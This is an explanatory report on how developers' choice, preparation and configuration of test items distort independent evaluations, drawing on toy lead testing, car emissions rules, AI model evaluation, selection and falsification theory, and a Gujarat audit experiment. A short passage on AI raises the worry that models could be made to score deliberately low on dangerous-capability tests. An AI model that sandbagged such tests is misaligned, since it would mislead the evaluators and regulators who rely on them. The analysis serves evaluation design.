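# Independent evaluation of systems that developers selected and configured for testing

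## Who chooses what an independent evaluator tests

In an independent evaluation, a product is tested by someone who did not make it, such as a regulator, a commercial laboratory, a research institute, or a consumer group. Such evaluations exist because buyers and governments have reason to doubt what a company reports about its own goods. But even a fully independent evaluator often tests an item that the company supplied.

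The US Consumer Product Safety Commission advises small businesses that make or import children's products to be cautious of "golden samples" from distant factories. A golden sample is an unusually good or specially prepared item that stands in for the ordinary ones. The factory sends it, the importer passes it to an accredited laboratory, the laboratory correctly finds no lead in it, and the importer certifies the toy. The factory then switches to a cheaper material that breaks the rules.

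A company can influence a test of this kind at three points. Selection is the choice of which item to test, such as a particular necklace. Preparation is whatever the company does to the item beforehand, such as running in an engine or replacing a worn part. Configuration is how the item is set up during the test, such as the idle speed of an engine or the sensitivity of an antivirus program. Abuse is hard to spot partly because all three have innocent uses. Somebody has to pick a unit, and a car has to idle at some speed.

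### An honest laboratory and an unrepresentative item

A small sample can miss a hazard even when nobody cheats. CPSC describes a set of ten supposedly identical necklaces in which eight clasps had no detectable lead and two had many hundreds of parts per million, compared with a legal limit of 100 for total lead. A laboratory that received one necklace at random would have had an 80 per cent chance of reporting it clean. With three drawn at random, the chance that all are clean is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 per cent. A supplier who knew which clasps contained lead could raise that to 100 per cent by choosing the samples, and the laboratory's report would still be accurate for the necklaces it tested.

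The margin of error in a laboratory report covers uncertainty from the instrument and the method. CPSC gives the example of a reading of 90 parts per million with an uncertainty of 20 either way. The true value might be 110, so the manufacturer may have to test more samples or may be unable to certify the product. The margin does not account for the chance that the next necklace in the box has a different clasp. CPSC reports that when products fail chemical limits, measurement uncertainty is usually not the cause.

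US law on children's products treats undue influence on laboratories and the selection of samples as separate problems. The rule that CPSC proposed in the Federal Register (2010) covered them in different provisions. The first would have required manufacturers to adopt a written policy against undue influence, train the relevant staff every year and notify the agency immediately of any attempt to hide or sway results. The second covered how manufacturers pick samples. A manufacturer could comply fully with the first and still submit a golden sample, meaning one specially chosen or prepared to pass.

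### From random samples to representative ones

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversaw hundreds of recalls of toys and other children's products in 2007 and 2008. In *Supplemental Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler* (2011), Adler says these recalls led Congress to require that independent laboratories test such products before they go on sale. The 2008 law that created this requirement also called for periodic tests afterwards, on "random samples".

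CPSC at first used "random" in its statistical sense. Its 2010 proposal required every unit in a production run to have an equal chance of selection. For example, a manufacturer planning to make 50,000 units and test twelve could pick the twelve at random before production began. The agency considered and rejected two looser definitions, one accepting any sample that nobody had deliberately singled out for testing in advance, and the other accepting any sample that adequately represented the pool. It rejected both, reasoning that unless every unit has an equal chance of selection, the test results give no statistical basis for judging the untested units.

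That version never took effect. In August 2011 Congress replaced "random" with "representative". According to Commissioner Nancy Nord's statement attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2012), the statistical definition would have made picking samples excessively burdensome. Nord opposed the rule that followed, so she was not a neutral source. But Adler, who supported the rule, also describes the 2011 law as relief after small manufacturers complained about the cost of outside testing.

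The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Testing and Labeling Pertaining to Product Certification Regarding Representative Samples* (2012) defines a representative sample as one that gives the manufacturer a basis for inferring that the untested units comply. The manufacturer can still select samples at random, but it can also rely on knowledge of the product. For example, paint from a well-mixed container is the same throughout, so any portion can be tested, and one bicycle handlebar can represent others of the same steel and dimensions in a strength test.

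CPSC rejected a commenter's simpler standard, which would have counted any sample as representative so long as it was not golden, calling it an attempt to prove a negative. Suppose a manufacturer tests units from the first 400 of a run of 100,000. Those units are not golden if the manufacturer has no reason to think the first 400 are better than the rest, but the results still apply only to the tested units unless it has reason to think the other 99,600 are like them. The manufacturer needs positive grounds for believing that the units are alike, rather than mere ignorance of any difference, which CPSC pointed out can be wilful.

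The commissioners passed the rule by two votes to one but disagreed on how much it demanded. Nord quoted a colleague who had voted for it and summed it up as "don't make golden samples", and she thought Congress had probably meant no more than that. She objected mainly to the paperwork. Manufacturers must record how they chose their samples and why the choice supports an inference, and keep the record for five years. Agency staff estimated that drafting these records would cost up to $32.5 million at first and up to $13 million on a continuing basis, and Nord expected almost nobody to read them. Chairman Tenenbaum (2012) answered in *Statement of Chairman Inez M. Tenenbaum* that an enforcement agency cannot routinely rely on oral assurances, and that the records would help it find out how bad products had reached the market.

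CPSC seems right about the logic of inference, but its rule still lets the manufacturer choose the sample. The rule adds a written justification that an inspector can ask for later.

### Four routes to the evaluator

The most direct arrangement is in children's products, where the manufacturer (the equivalent of a developer) or importer chooses the units to be tested, and chooses and pays the laboratory that tests them. Firms can choose from more than 400 laboratories on six continents that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission has accepted, and the agency advises them to get two or three estimates.

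In American car regulation, the developer runs the tests and the regulator repeats some of them. According to the federal government's guide *How Vehicles Are Tested*, manufacturers measure the fuel economy of their own cars, usually pre-production prototypes, and report the figures to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which confirms about 15 to 20 per cent of them in its own laboratory. The manufacturer picks the car and pays for its own tests, and EPA decides which results to check. In *US: Compliance and Enforcement*, the reference site TransportPolicy reports that EPA picks about 10 per cent of all test groups (families of similar vehicles) at random and targets another 5 per cent, mostly because they use new technology or a new design, and sometimes because their certified emissions are very close to the limit.

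A repeat of this kind is called a confirmatory test. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confirmatory certification testing*, EPA can call in the manufacturer's test vehicle and move certain adjustable parts to any setting they can physically reach, after weighing how likely such settings are on the road. EPA's result then replaces the manufacturer's. The power to call vehicles in was still in the code in August 2026. Because EPA is re-measuring a car that the manufacturer built and delivered, it is much more likely to catch a wrong measurement than an unusually good prototype. Random selection applies to the families of vehicles EPA checks, not to the car it receives. However, under the code's *Manufacturer-supplied production vehicles for testing*, EPA can also require a reasonable number of production vehicles, which it selects and which must be typical of those on sale.

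Regulator and manufacturer can also share the work on the same items. EPA's audits of vehicles and engines in production come close to this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, EPA sends the manufacturer a test order that names the configuration to test, the time and place of selection and the procedure for selecting, and the manufacturer must follow it. A related section, *Testing by the Administrator*, provides for cases in which EPA and the manufacturer each test the same engine or vehicle, presumably each bearing the cost of its own tests. Some other industries have fuller joint programmes, in which the two sides plan and run a whole series of tests together.

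In the remaining route, the evaluator bypasses the developer and buys, borrows or otherwise obtains the product from the people who use it. EPA also does this. Its *Vehicle Certification and Compliance Testing* describes tests on used vehicles, usually one to seven years old, and its *Private Vehicle Testing* explains how the agency recruits cars from private owners. EPA chooses and tests the cars itself, as a public programme rather than a service that the manufacturer buys. Tests on cars already in use have exposed some of the best-known emissions frauds. The sample is not perfectly random, because owners have to agree to lend their cars and careful owners may agree more readily than careless ones.

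In practice, regulators combine these routes. When the EPA simplified approval before production, it also began to require manufacturers to test vehicles already on the road (EPA, 1999). These vehicles come from ordinary use, but the manufacturer runs the test, and its reputation depends on the result.

### Which way the bias runs

A developer that controls the sample can shift the result, and an evaluator can infer the likely direction of any shift from the developer's interests. A car maker, for example, wants a high figure for fuel economy and a low one for exhaust gases, and might prepare two quite different cars for the two tests if the rules allowed it.

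The same holds for AI. A company that advertises its model as the best at programming gains from a high score on a programming test, so the worry is that it has supplied an unusually strong version or tuned the set-up to the test. Tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the incentive. If an evaluator tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power station's computers, a low score makes release easier, so the worry is that the company has supplied a version that performs below the model's real ability. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) noted a concern that systems might in future be manipulated to fail particular tests, so that the results would no longer reflect their underlying ability.

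A high score on a hacking test can help a developer sell its system to a firm that defends networks, but it can also give a government grounds to demand stronger protections. Whether the developer would prefer a high or low score therefore depends on the case, and such a preference is never proof that anyone has acted on it.

Knowing the direction of the selection bias is still useful, because a rule can counteract it. For exhaust emissions, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the manufacturer to select, within each group of similar vehicles, the configuration it expects to be worst for compliance. This is the opposite of a golden sample. If the worst configuration passes, the others probably will too, so a random draw is unnecessary. The weakness is that the manufacturer decides which configuration is worst.

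The rule on confirmatory tests, as worded before a February 2026 amendment, also stopped a manufacturer from running several tests on one car and submitting the best result. If the manufacturer ran a series of tests and EPA did not intervene, the data from the last test counted. The manufacturer could in principle still stop testing as soon as it got a result it liked.

### What the sample is when the product is an AI model

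A headline such as "the model scored 60 per cent" identifies the tested product only broadly. What the evaluator tested also depends on several other choices, which in AI are together usually called the configuration.

Developers choose, among other things, which checkpoint an evaluator tests. Checkpoints are copies of a model's state that developers save at intervals during training. Two checkpoints from the same training run can behave differently, and the one an evaluator receives some weeks before release may not be the one customers get.

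Safeguards also affect what an evaluator can measure. They include training that makes a model refuse certain requests and filters that block harmful questions or answers. These make dangerous capabilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to answer a question about pathogens reveals little about what it knows. AISI lists breaking through the safeguards among its methods for this reason. Alternatively, the developer can supply a reduced-safeguard model, also called "helpful-only" or "railfree", with the refusals or filters removed.

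Such a model is useful here because it deliberately differs from the one on sale. It serves the same purpose as the worst-case car. It would be useless for testing the safeguards themselves, because the evaluator needs the version that customers will use for that. Whether an AI sample is representative therefore depends on what the test is for, just as CPSC's handlebar is representative for a strength test but might not be for a test of its paint.

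The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and the chance to try again. AISI calls it scaffolding and describes it as a set of tools, a prompting procedure and error handling. A model that can run code and read the error messages will solve problems that it could not solve in a single reply. Its performance also depends on how much text it may produce, how many attempts it has, how long it may run and how much money the evaluator will spend on computing.

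Elicitation is the effort to find the settings that bring out a model's strongest performance. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting settings such as "temperature" (which controls how varied the model's answers are), giving the model extra training on the subject, and building better scaffolding. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. A model can also look more capable than it is if evaluators refine their set-up on the same tasks they later use to score it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate. The institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a determined user might get out of a system. Its quickest round of automated tests, which takes a few days, gave it low confidence that it had seen a model's most advanced abilities.

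A developer can get a flattering result without changing the model, whether a high or a low score would look better. It can raise the score with a well-equipped harness and a large budget, or lower it with a bare interface and a short deadline.

Unlike necklaces or cars, copies of an AI model are identical. A checkpoint is a file, and every copy contains the same numbers, so CPSC's question about the other 99,600 units does not arise. A model may still answer the same question differently from one run to the next, which is a reason to repeat a test many times. Instead of sampling copies, an evaluator needs to establish that the tested file and the set-up around it match those in use.

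A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it overnight for every customer and keep the name. Under CPSC's 2010 proposal, a toy maker that switched to a new paint would have made a "material change" and needed a fresh test, but the toys already sold would have stayed the same. With a hosted model, the earlier version may no longer be available for comparison. AISI suggested that evaluators test again after significant updates, including new tools such as web search, further training for a special field, or the ability to take in longer texts. It also gave a reason to retest that has no obvious parallel in toys: outsiders may discover a better harness or a new way around the safeguards, making the model more capable in users' hands even though its developer has changed nothing.

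All this makes the best method for cars, borrowing one from a stranger, less effective for AI models. If a developer has published a model's file, an evaluator can download it, and the developer then has no say in the test. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is to open an ordinary customer account, but every answer still comes from the developer's machines.

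## What theory says about tests on a selected or altered sample

When a developer tests many variants of a product and reports only the best score, the winning variant is probably better than the others, but it probably also benefited from luck. Its score will probably be lower in a new test because the luck is unlikely to repeat. This practice is called best-of-N selection, where N is the number of variants or, if there is only one variant, the number of times the developer ran the test.

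### How much of a winning score is luck

Assume that the true quality of the variants follows a bell curve (a normal distribution) with average μ and standard deviation τ. Each test adds an independent error, also bell-shaped, with standard deviation σ. Variances of independent quantities add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + σ²). The highest of N draws from a bell curve lies, on average, m(N) standard deviations above the centre. The value of m(N) is 0 for a single draw, about 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.5 for 100. So

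expected winning score = μ + m(N) · √(τ² + σ²)

When a variant scores x points above the average, on average a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of those points comes from real quality and the rest, σ²/(τ² + σ²), comes from error. The same shares hold for the winner, because once its score is known, the other variants' scores provide no further information about its error.

Meta privately tested 27 variants (N = 27) on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by users' votes. As an illustration, if the variants' true scores have a standard deviation (τ) of 20 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation (σ) of 15, the combined standard deviation is √(400 + 225) = 25. The top-scoring variant should then score about 50 points, or two standard deviations, above the average variant. Of those 50 points, 32 (400/625) are real and 18 are luck.

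How much a score falls on a retest depends on what the evaluator retests. The score should fall by 18 points if the evaluator tests the winning variant again, and by the full 50 if it picks one of the 27 variants at random. A golden sample is an example of the second case, because customers get the ordinary units. An AI developer can release the winning variant, in which case its users get the remaining 32 points. EPA's confirmatory tests repeat the measurement on the same car, so they remove only the part of the gain that came from luck.

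Selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a rival submits a single model whose true quality is 40 points above μ. The developer with 27 variants can expect to lead by 10 points, although its winner's true quality is 8 points lower than the rival's. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a simulation in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one that entered only once. In another of the paper's simulations, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points, which corresponds to a combined standard deviation of about 27 under the formula above.

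Because m(N) grows slowly, most of the gain comes from the first few variants. With the same spreads, the gain is 21 points for three variants and 38 for ten, while going from 27 to 100 adds only about 13. A rule that allows developers "a few" private attempts therefore leaves much of the problem in place.

Luck adds the most to the winner's score when the variants are all equally good, because a clearly better variant needs less luck to win. If τ is zero, 27 tries give a gain of 2.0 × 15 = 30 points, all from luck, compared with 18 points from luck when the variants really differ. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) proves a more general version for scores that build up step by step, showing that true differences between models can only reduce the part of the winner's score that comes from selection.

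The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high even when developers hide nothing, because the reader is picking the highest of several noisy scores. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that this overstates the leading score by between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points across 14 AI benchmarks. They tested a correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by 2.38 points on average before the correction and by 0.73 after it. Among equally good models, the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret does not reduce the excess, because it comes from sampling noise and not from developers tuning their models to known questions.

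A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities would report the lowest-scoring of its 27 variants, and the expected score would be 50 points too low.

### When the evaluator knows about the selection

An evaluator who knows N, τ and σ could subtract the expected luck, and can sometimes do better than that. In the model in *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021), the evaluator wants to know the quality of the product as a whole, so differences between individual units count as noise. The evaluator can learn more or less from the highest of N results than from one result picked at random, depending on the shape of the noise distribution.

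Suppose the noise in scores is normal and good products score one standard deviation higher than bad ones on average. The evaluator sees one score and approves the product if the score exceeds a cutoff, set so that only 5 per cent of bad products pass. If the score is a single random draw, the cutoff is 1.64 standard deviations above the bad products' average, and about 26 per cent of good products pass. If the evaluator knows that the score is the best of ten draws, it raises the cutoff to 2.57 standard deviations above that average to keep the bad products' pass rate at 5 per cent. About 45 per cent of good products then pass.

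This works because the highest of ten normal draws varies less than a single draw, with a standard deviation of about 0.59 instead of 1. Selection raises the scores of good and bad products by the same amount, and the higher cutoff offsets that increase. The gap between good and bad products therefore stays the same, but there is less noise around it.

Exponential noise gives the opposite result. It is never negative but occasionally very large, and the highest of ten draws varies more than a single draw, with a standard deviation of 1.24 instead of 1. Selection also makes bad products harder to identify. If bad products have a true value of 0 and good products a true value of 1, good products never score below 1, so a score below 1 proves that a product is bad. A single draw falls below 1 for 63 per cent of bad products. The best of ten falls below 1 only if all ten draws do, which happens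 about 1 per cent of the time.

The general condition uses F(x), the probability that the noise is below x. The highest of N draws is below x only if all N draws are, which has probability F(x) to the power N. Di Tillio and colleagues consider a single reported score and assume that the noise has a log-concave density, which rules out very heavy tails. They prove that more selection always helps the evaluator if log(−log F(x)) is a concave function of x, meaning that its graph bends downwards, and always harms the evaluator if the function is convex. If the graph is a straight line, the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and selection makes no difference, because taking the best of N shifts the distribution of scores up by log N without changing its shape. Roughly speaking, selection helps when very high readings are rarer than under a Gumbel distribution and harms when they are more common.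 If the graph bends downwards in some places and upwards in others, the effect can depend on the decision the evaluator has to make.

With normal noise, a large enough N would reveal the product's quality completely, but the improvement is slow. Even with the best of 1,000, the evaluator in the example above approves only about 86 per cent of good products at the same false-approval rate. With logistic noise, which looks much like normal noise but has thicker tails, each increase in N helps the evaluator, but no N is large enough to reveal quality completely.

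Di Tillio and colleagues conclude from this that, if extra tests cost the manufacturer little enough and the noise is normally distributed, an evaluator does better by looking at one result that the manufacturer chose than by paying for a random sample of any size. The manufacturer then does most of the testing at its own expense. One of their examples is the French *agrégation*, a competitive examination for teachers, in which candidates draw two subjects and choose the one they prefer, and the examiners know that there were two.

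### When the evaluator does not know

Most evaluators are worse informed than those examiners. Suppose the manufacturer submits the best of ten draws, but the evaluator thinks it is looking at a single draw and keeps the cutoff of 1.64. A bad product fails only if all ten draws fall below the cutoff, so the rate of false approvals rises from 5 per cent to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Good products pass about 95 per cent of the time. As N grows, the approval rate approaches 100 per cent for good and bad products alike, so the test no longer helps the evaluator tell them apart.

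An evaluator fooled by selection is not always worse off than one who tests an unselected sample. Di Tillio and colleagues work through a case with two draws, symmetric noise and an evaluator who was undecided before the test, in which the harm from extra false approvals exactly offsets the benefit of approving good products that would otherwise have been rejected. An evaluator who leaned slightly towards rejecting gains, because the extra good products it approves benefit it more than the extra bad ones harm it. That gain disappears when N is large, since nearly all the bad products then pass too.

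If the evaluator suspects selection but does not know N, a little uncertainty leaves the benefits intact and a lot tends to harm the evaluator, according to Di Tillio and colleagues, but a full account is still an open problem. One likely consequence is that honest manufacturers have a reason to start selecting too. In the example, suppose half of all manufacturers submit a single draw and half submit the best of ten, and the evaluator cannot tell them apart. To keep false approvals at 5 per cent overall, it needs a cutoff of about 2.35. A good product then passes 61 per cent of the time if its manufacturer selects, but only 9 per cent of the time if its manufacturer does not, down from 26 per cent when nobody selected.

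The stopping rule matters as well as the number of tests. A manufacturer may keep testing until a result clears some internal bar, and then submit that result. The American rule that counted the last test in a series allowed this. With normally distributed noise, reporting the best of a known number of results helps the evaluator, but Di Tillio and colleagues show that cutting off all results below a bar harms the evaluator. If the bar is one standard deviation above the bad products' average, only about 16 per cent of good products pass at a false-approval rate of 5 per cent, even though the evaluator knows where the bar is. The evaluator doesn't know how many attempts were made. A bad product needs about six attempts on average to clear that bar and a good one needs two, so a complete log of the tests would be useful evidence in itself.

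### When the manufacturer alters the item

A manufacturer can also change how the item behaves in the test. Volkswagen, for example, sold cars with software that cut emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, asked what kind of test a regulator should design if it expects manufacturers to do this.

In their model, a car's true score measures how far it beats the legal emissions limit, and a car complies if its score is zero or above. The regulator wants to approve exactly the cars that comply, while the manufacturer wants every car approved. After the regulator announces the test, the manufacturer can secretly make a car with one score look like a car with another. The cost of faking a score rises with the distance between the two scores, and it can include engineering work, expected fines or damage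 to the firm's reputation. The model also assumes that faking a large improvement in one step costs no more than faking it in two.

Perez-Richet and Skreta illustrate the result with cars whose true scores are spread evenly between −3 and +2. Approval is worth 1 to the manufacturer, and faking an improvement of d points costs γ · d/(1 + d), where γ measures how expensive cheating is. Suppose γ is 2 and the regulator sets the pass mark at the true limit of zero. Faking a pass for a car at −0.2 then costs 0.33, which is less than approval is worth, and manufacturers will cheat for every car down to −1.

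If the regulator raises the pass mark to +1, the manufacturer of a car exactly at the legal limit would have to spend 2 × 1/2 = 1 to reach it, which is all that approval is worth. Cheating would cost more than that for any car below the limit, so the manufacturers of those cars don't cheat. Compliant cars between 0 and +1 are closer to the mark, so cheating costs their manufacturers less than approval is worth, and they cheat to pass. The regulator therefore approves every compliant car and no others. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this "productive falsification" and prove that the best test has to rely on it.

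When cheating is cheaper, a higher pass mark is not enough.

| Cost of cheating (γ) | Pass mark | Compliant cars approved | Cars just below the limit approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 100% | 0% |
| 1.3 | +2, the highest possible | 100% | 13% |
| 1 | +2, the highest possible | 80% | 13% |
| 0 | none is useful | 0% | 0% |

With γ at 1.3, the manufacturer of a car just below the limit could cheat to raise its result to +2 at a cost of about 0.87 and gain 0.13 overall. The regulator prevents this by approving such cars at random 13 per cent of the time, which gives the manufacturer just as much without cheating and is better than approving all of them. With γ at 1, manufacturers of very dirty cars would start to cheat as well, so the regulator has to make passing less valuable and turn away a fifth of the compliant cars. If cheating costs nothing, the regulator learns nothing from the test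 and has to rely on what it believed beforehand. Here it rejects every car because the average car breaks the limit.

The advice to set the standard above the real requirement is simple to use, but it makes compliant manufacturers pay for cheating that would be unnecessary under an honest test. Perez-Richet and Skreta note that this can consume more than half of what those manufacturers would otherwise gain. With γ at 2, their version of the test approves a compliant car half a point above the limit only a third of the time if its maker does not cheat. A regulator would probably struggle to defend that in public. A margin that engineers can meet by building cleaner cars would be easier to justify, but the model treats the quality of the cars as fixed.

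### What detection adds

Perez-Richet and Skreta then suppose that the regulator can see how much the manufacturer cheats. If the regulator could also commit to rejecting any manufacturer it catches, that would solve the problem. They study the harder case, in which the regulator can't make that commitment and approves whatever seems worth approving on balance. Detecting cheating still helps in this case, provided the test has more than two grades.

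Their simplest version has two kinds of car, good and bad, and three grades. Suppose there are 30 good cars and 70 bad ones, and the harm from approving a bad car equals the benefit from approving a good one. The test gives 20 good cars the top grade and 10 the middle grade. It gives 10 bad cars the middle grade and fails the other 60. The middle grade then holds equal numbers of good and bad cars, so the regulator is just willing to approve them, and the manufacturer gets 40 approvals.

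If the manufacturer disguises some bad cars as good ones, more bad cars get the middle grade. The regulator sees this and stops approving cars with that grade, so the manufacturer loses 20 approvals. It can disguise at most 30 bad cars before the regulator stops approving the top grade too, and 20 of those 30 would get the top grade. These 20 approvals bring the total back to 40, so the manufacturer gains nothing even if cheating is free.

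The regulator approves 30 good cars and 10 bad ones, which gives it two-thirds of the value of perfect information. Without detection, unrestricted cheating would leave it with nothing. In this two-type model, the best possible test uses a continuous range of grades and guarantees the regulator at least half the value of perfect information, whatever the odds and the stakes. A test with three grades achieves at least 80 per cent of what the best test does. So an evaluator that can detect manipulation should probably publish how much it found alongside a graded result, rather than only a pass or fail.

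### Why silence should count as bad news

The manufacturer could also submit nothing, but an old argument in economics holds that this should not help it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may not lie, but may say as little as it likes. If it says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If it says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. Every seller whose product is better than the worst gains by disclosing its quality, so buyers end up learning the quality of every product, a result economists call unravelling.

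Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and can report or conceal each one. The buyer assumes the worst about anything concealed, so the salesman does best to report everything that matters. When the buyer in Milgrom's model has time for only a few of the facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. This is the same situation as a best-of-N submission with a known N.

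Besides a ban on lying, the argument requires that checking a claim cost almost nothing and that the buyer know the seller is informed. The hardest condition, which Milgrom states, is that the buyer must be able to verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He suggested modelling the case where nobody can check how many facts the seller has, but did not pursue it.

Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, half of all sellers have never tested their product, and buyers cannot tell whether a silent seller has no result or a bad one. Buyers will then expect a silent seller's product to have a quality of about 41 on average, so every seller with a result below 41 keeps quiet. Even if only one seller in ten has never tested, sellers still hide results below 24.

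Developers are under less pressure to report results if they can enter a test, see how it is going and withdraw without outsiders knowing, because outsiders cannot distinguish them from developers who never took part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot that allowed this kind of withdrawal. A public list of everyone who started would restore much of the pressure, because outsiders could see who had started but not reported a result.

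Unravelling can fail for other reasons. Hotz and Xiao (2006), in *Strategic Information Disclosure*, show that when products have several attributes and buyers differ in what they want, a firm may prefer not to disclose even if disclosure is free and its product is good. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed the evidence, focusing on healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not happen in practice. It seems safer for an evaluator to treat the unravelling argument as a reason to make non-disclosure visible than as a prediction that developers will disclose.

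### What the models leave out

The best-of-N formula assumes the variants are independent. Checkpoints from one training run have a lot in common, as do cars from one production line, and whatever the variants share cannot help one beat the others. If half of the combined variance in the example were common to all 27 variants, the expected gain would fall from 50 points to about 35. Using the formula also requires knowing σ and τ. An evaluator can estimate σ by repeating a test, but can estimate τ only by seeing the variants that lost.

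The two models that include an evaluator, one of selection and one of falsification, assume that it knows the shape of the noise or the cost of cheating, knows how common bad products are, and can move its cutoff freely. A real regulator often has to use a cutoff fixed by law. CPSC, for example, cannot fail a necklace with 90 parts per million of lead just because it suspects that the factory tried ten clasps first.

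The evaluator in these models also wants the right answer. Dranove and Jin leave open whether certifiers report accurately, since some have financial ties to the sellers they assess. A toy maker that chooses and pays its own laboratory creates a similar conflict of interest, which neither model covers.

Most of the models describe a single encounter. Grossman chose this setting because a seller with no future customers has the strongest reason to mislead. Repeat business might make developers more honest than his seller, but it would also let them learn how a particular evaluator works, which might make them better at cheating. Each model also covers only one kind of manipulation, whereas a developer could combine several by choosing its best variant, tuning it for the test and withdrawing if the result is still disappointing.

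## Experiments and pooled trials on letting the tested party control the test

The best evidence on how an evaluator behaves when it depends on the tested company for its next job comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Researchers and the state regulator changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at about half of a group of factories and kept the old system at the rest.

### The Gujarat experiment

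In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered plants with a high potential for pollution to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

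Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

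The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 under the usual system and put 233 under a new one for 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of the 233 and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these "backchecks" would happen but not where. In the second year, their pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

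Near the end of the second year the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the usual system, whose auditors had no warning. The researchers could then compare two readings of the same pollutant at the same plant. The approximate shares of readings within the legal limit were:

| | Auditors' reports | Backchecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual system | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

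The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

Under the usual system, auditors reported airborne particle readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself at 73 per cent of plants. The backchecks found only 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit, which rules out the possibility that plants were cleaning up just enough to comply. The auditors also reported fewer very clean plants than the backchecks found, presumably because it was cheaper to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a low one.

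Advance notice probably accounts for little of the gap. Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both systems, so a plant could have run its pollution controls specially for the day. But plants under the new system had the same notice, and the gap there was only about 5 points.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, a drop that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 per cent. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. This is probably because those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened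 closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was less than 50 per cent over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it tenfold. The size of the average reduction is less certain than its direction, since capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings roughly halves the estimate. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine, because the plants concerned had long records of violations.

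### Which parts of the package worked

Every plant under the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. An auditor with higher pay and no supervision could take the money without doing better work. With backchecks but no random assignment, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient, because plants would choose whom to hire.

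In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Within the same firm, auditors were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules, so the difference can't be explained by the new system merely attracting more honest firms. Extra income can't explain it either, because a firm could have spent the money on better work for all its clients.

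The evidence on two parts of the new system, accuracy pay and backchecks, is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, after allowing for trends. But the researchers introduced the bonus for every auditor in the new system at the same time, just after showing them how their first-year readings would have scored and as they reassigned auditors, so any of these changes might have contributed. Auditors working under the usual system reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a surprise backcheck. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

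In 2013, the researchers who studied auditing in Gujarat reported that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. Gujarat soon ended that practice. According to 3ie, a non-profit that supported the study, the state's revised scheme of January 2015 allocated auditors at random, set their fee in advance and had academic auditors do rechecks. Software has made the assignments across the state since March 2015, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

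Neither 3ie nor J-PAL, the research network to which all four researchers belong, reports a second randomised trial of the audit rules. Three of the four later helped run an experiment in Surat, where a market in pollution permits cut emissions by 20 to 30 per cent. The plants in that study already had monitors sending live readings, so it tested the market rather than the evaluator's independence. It is therefore unknown whether the gains in honesty have lasted. Duflo and colleagues warned that the backcheckers might eventually collude with the auditors.

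### Trials that drug makers pay for

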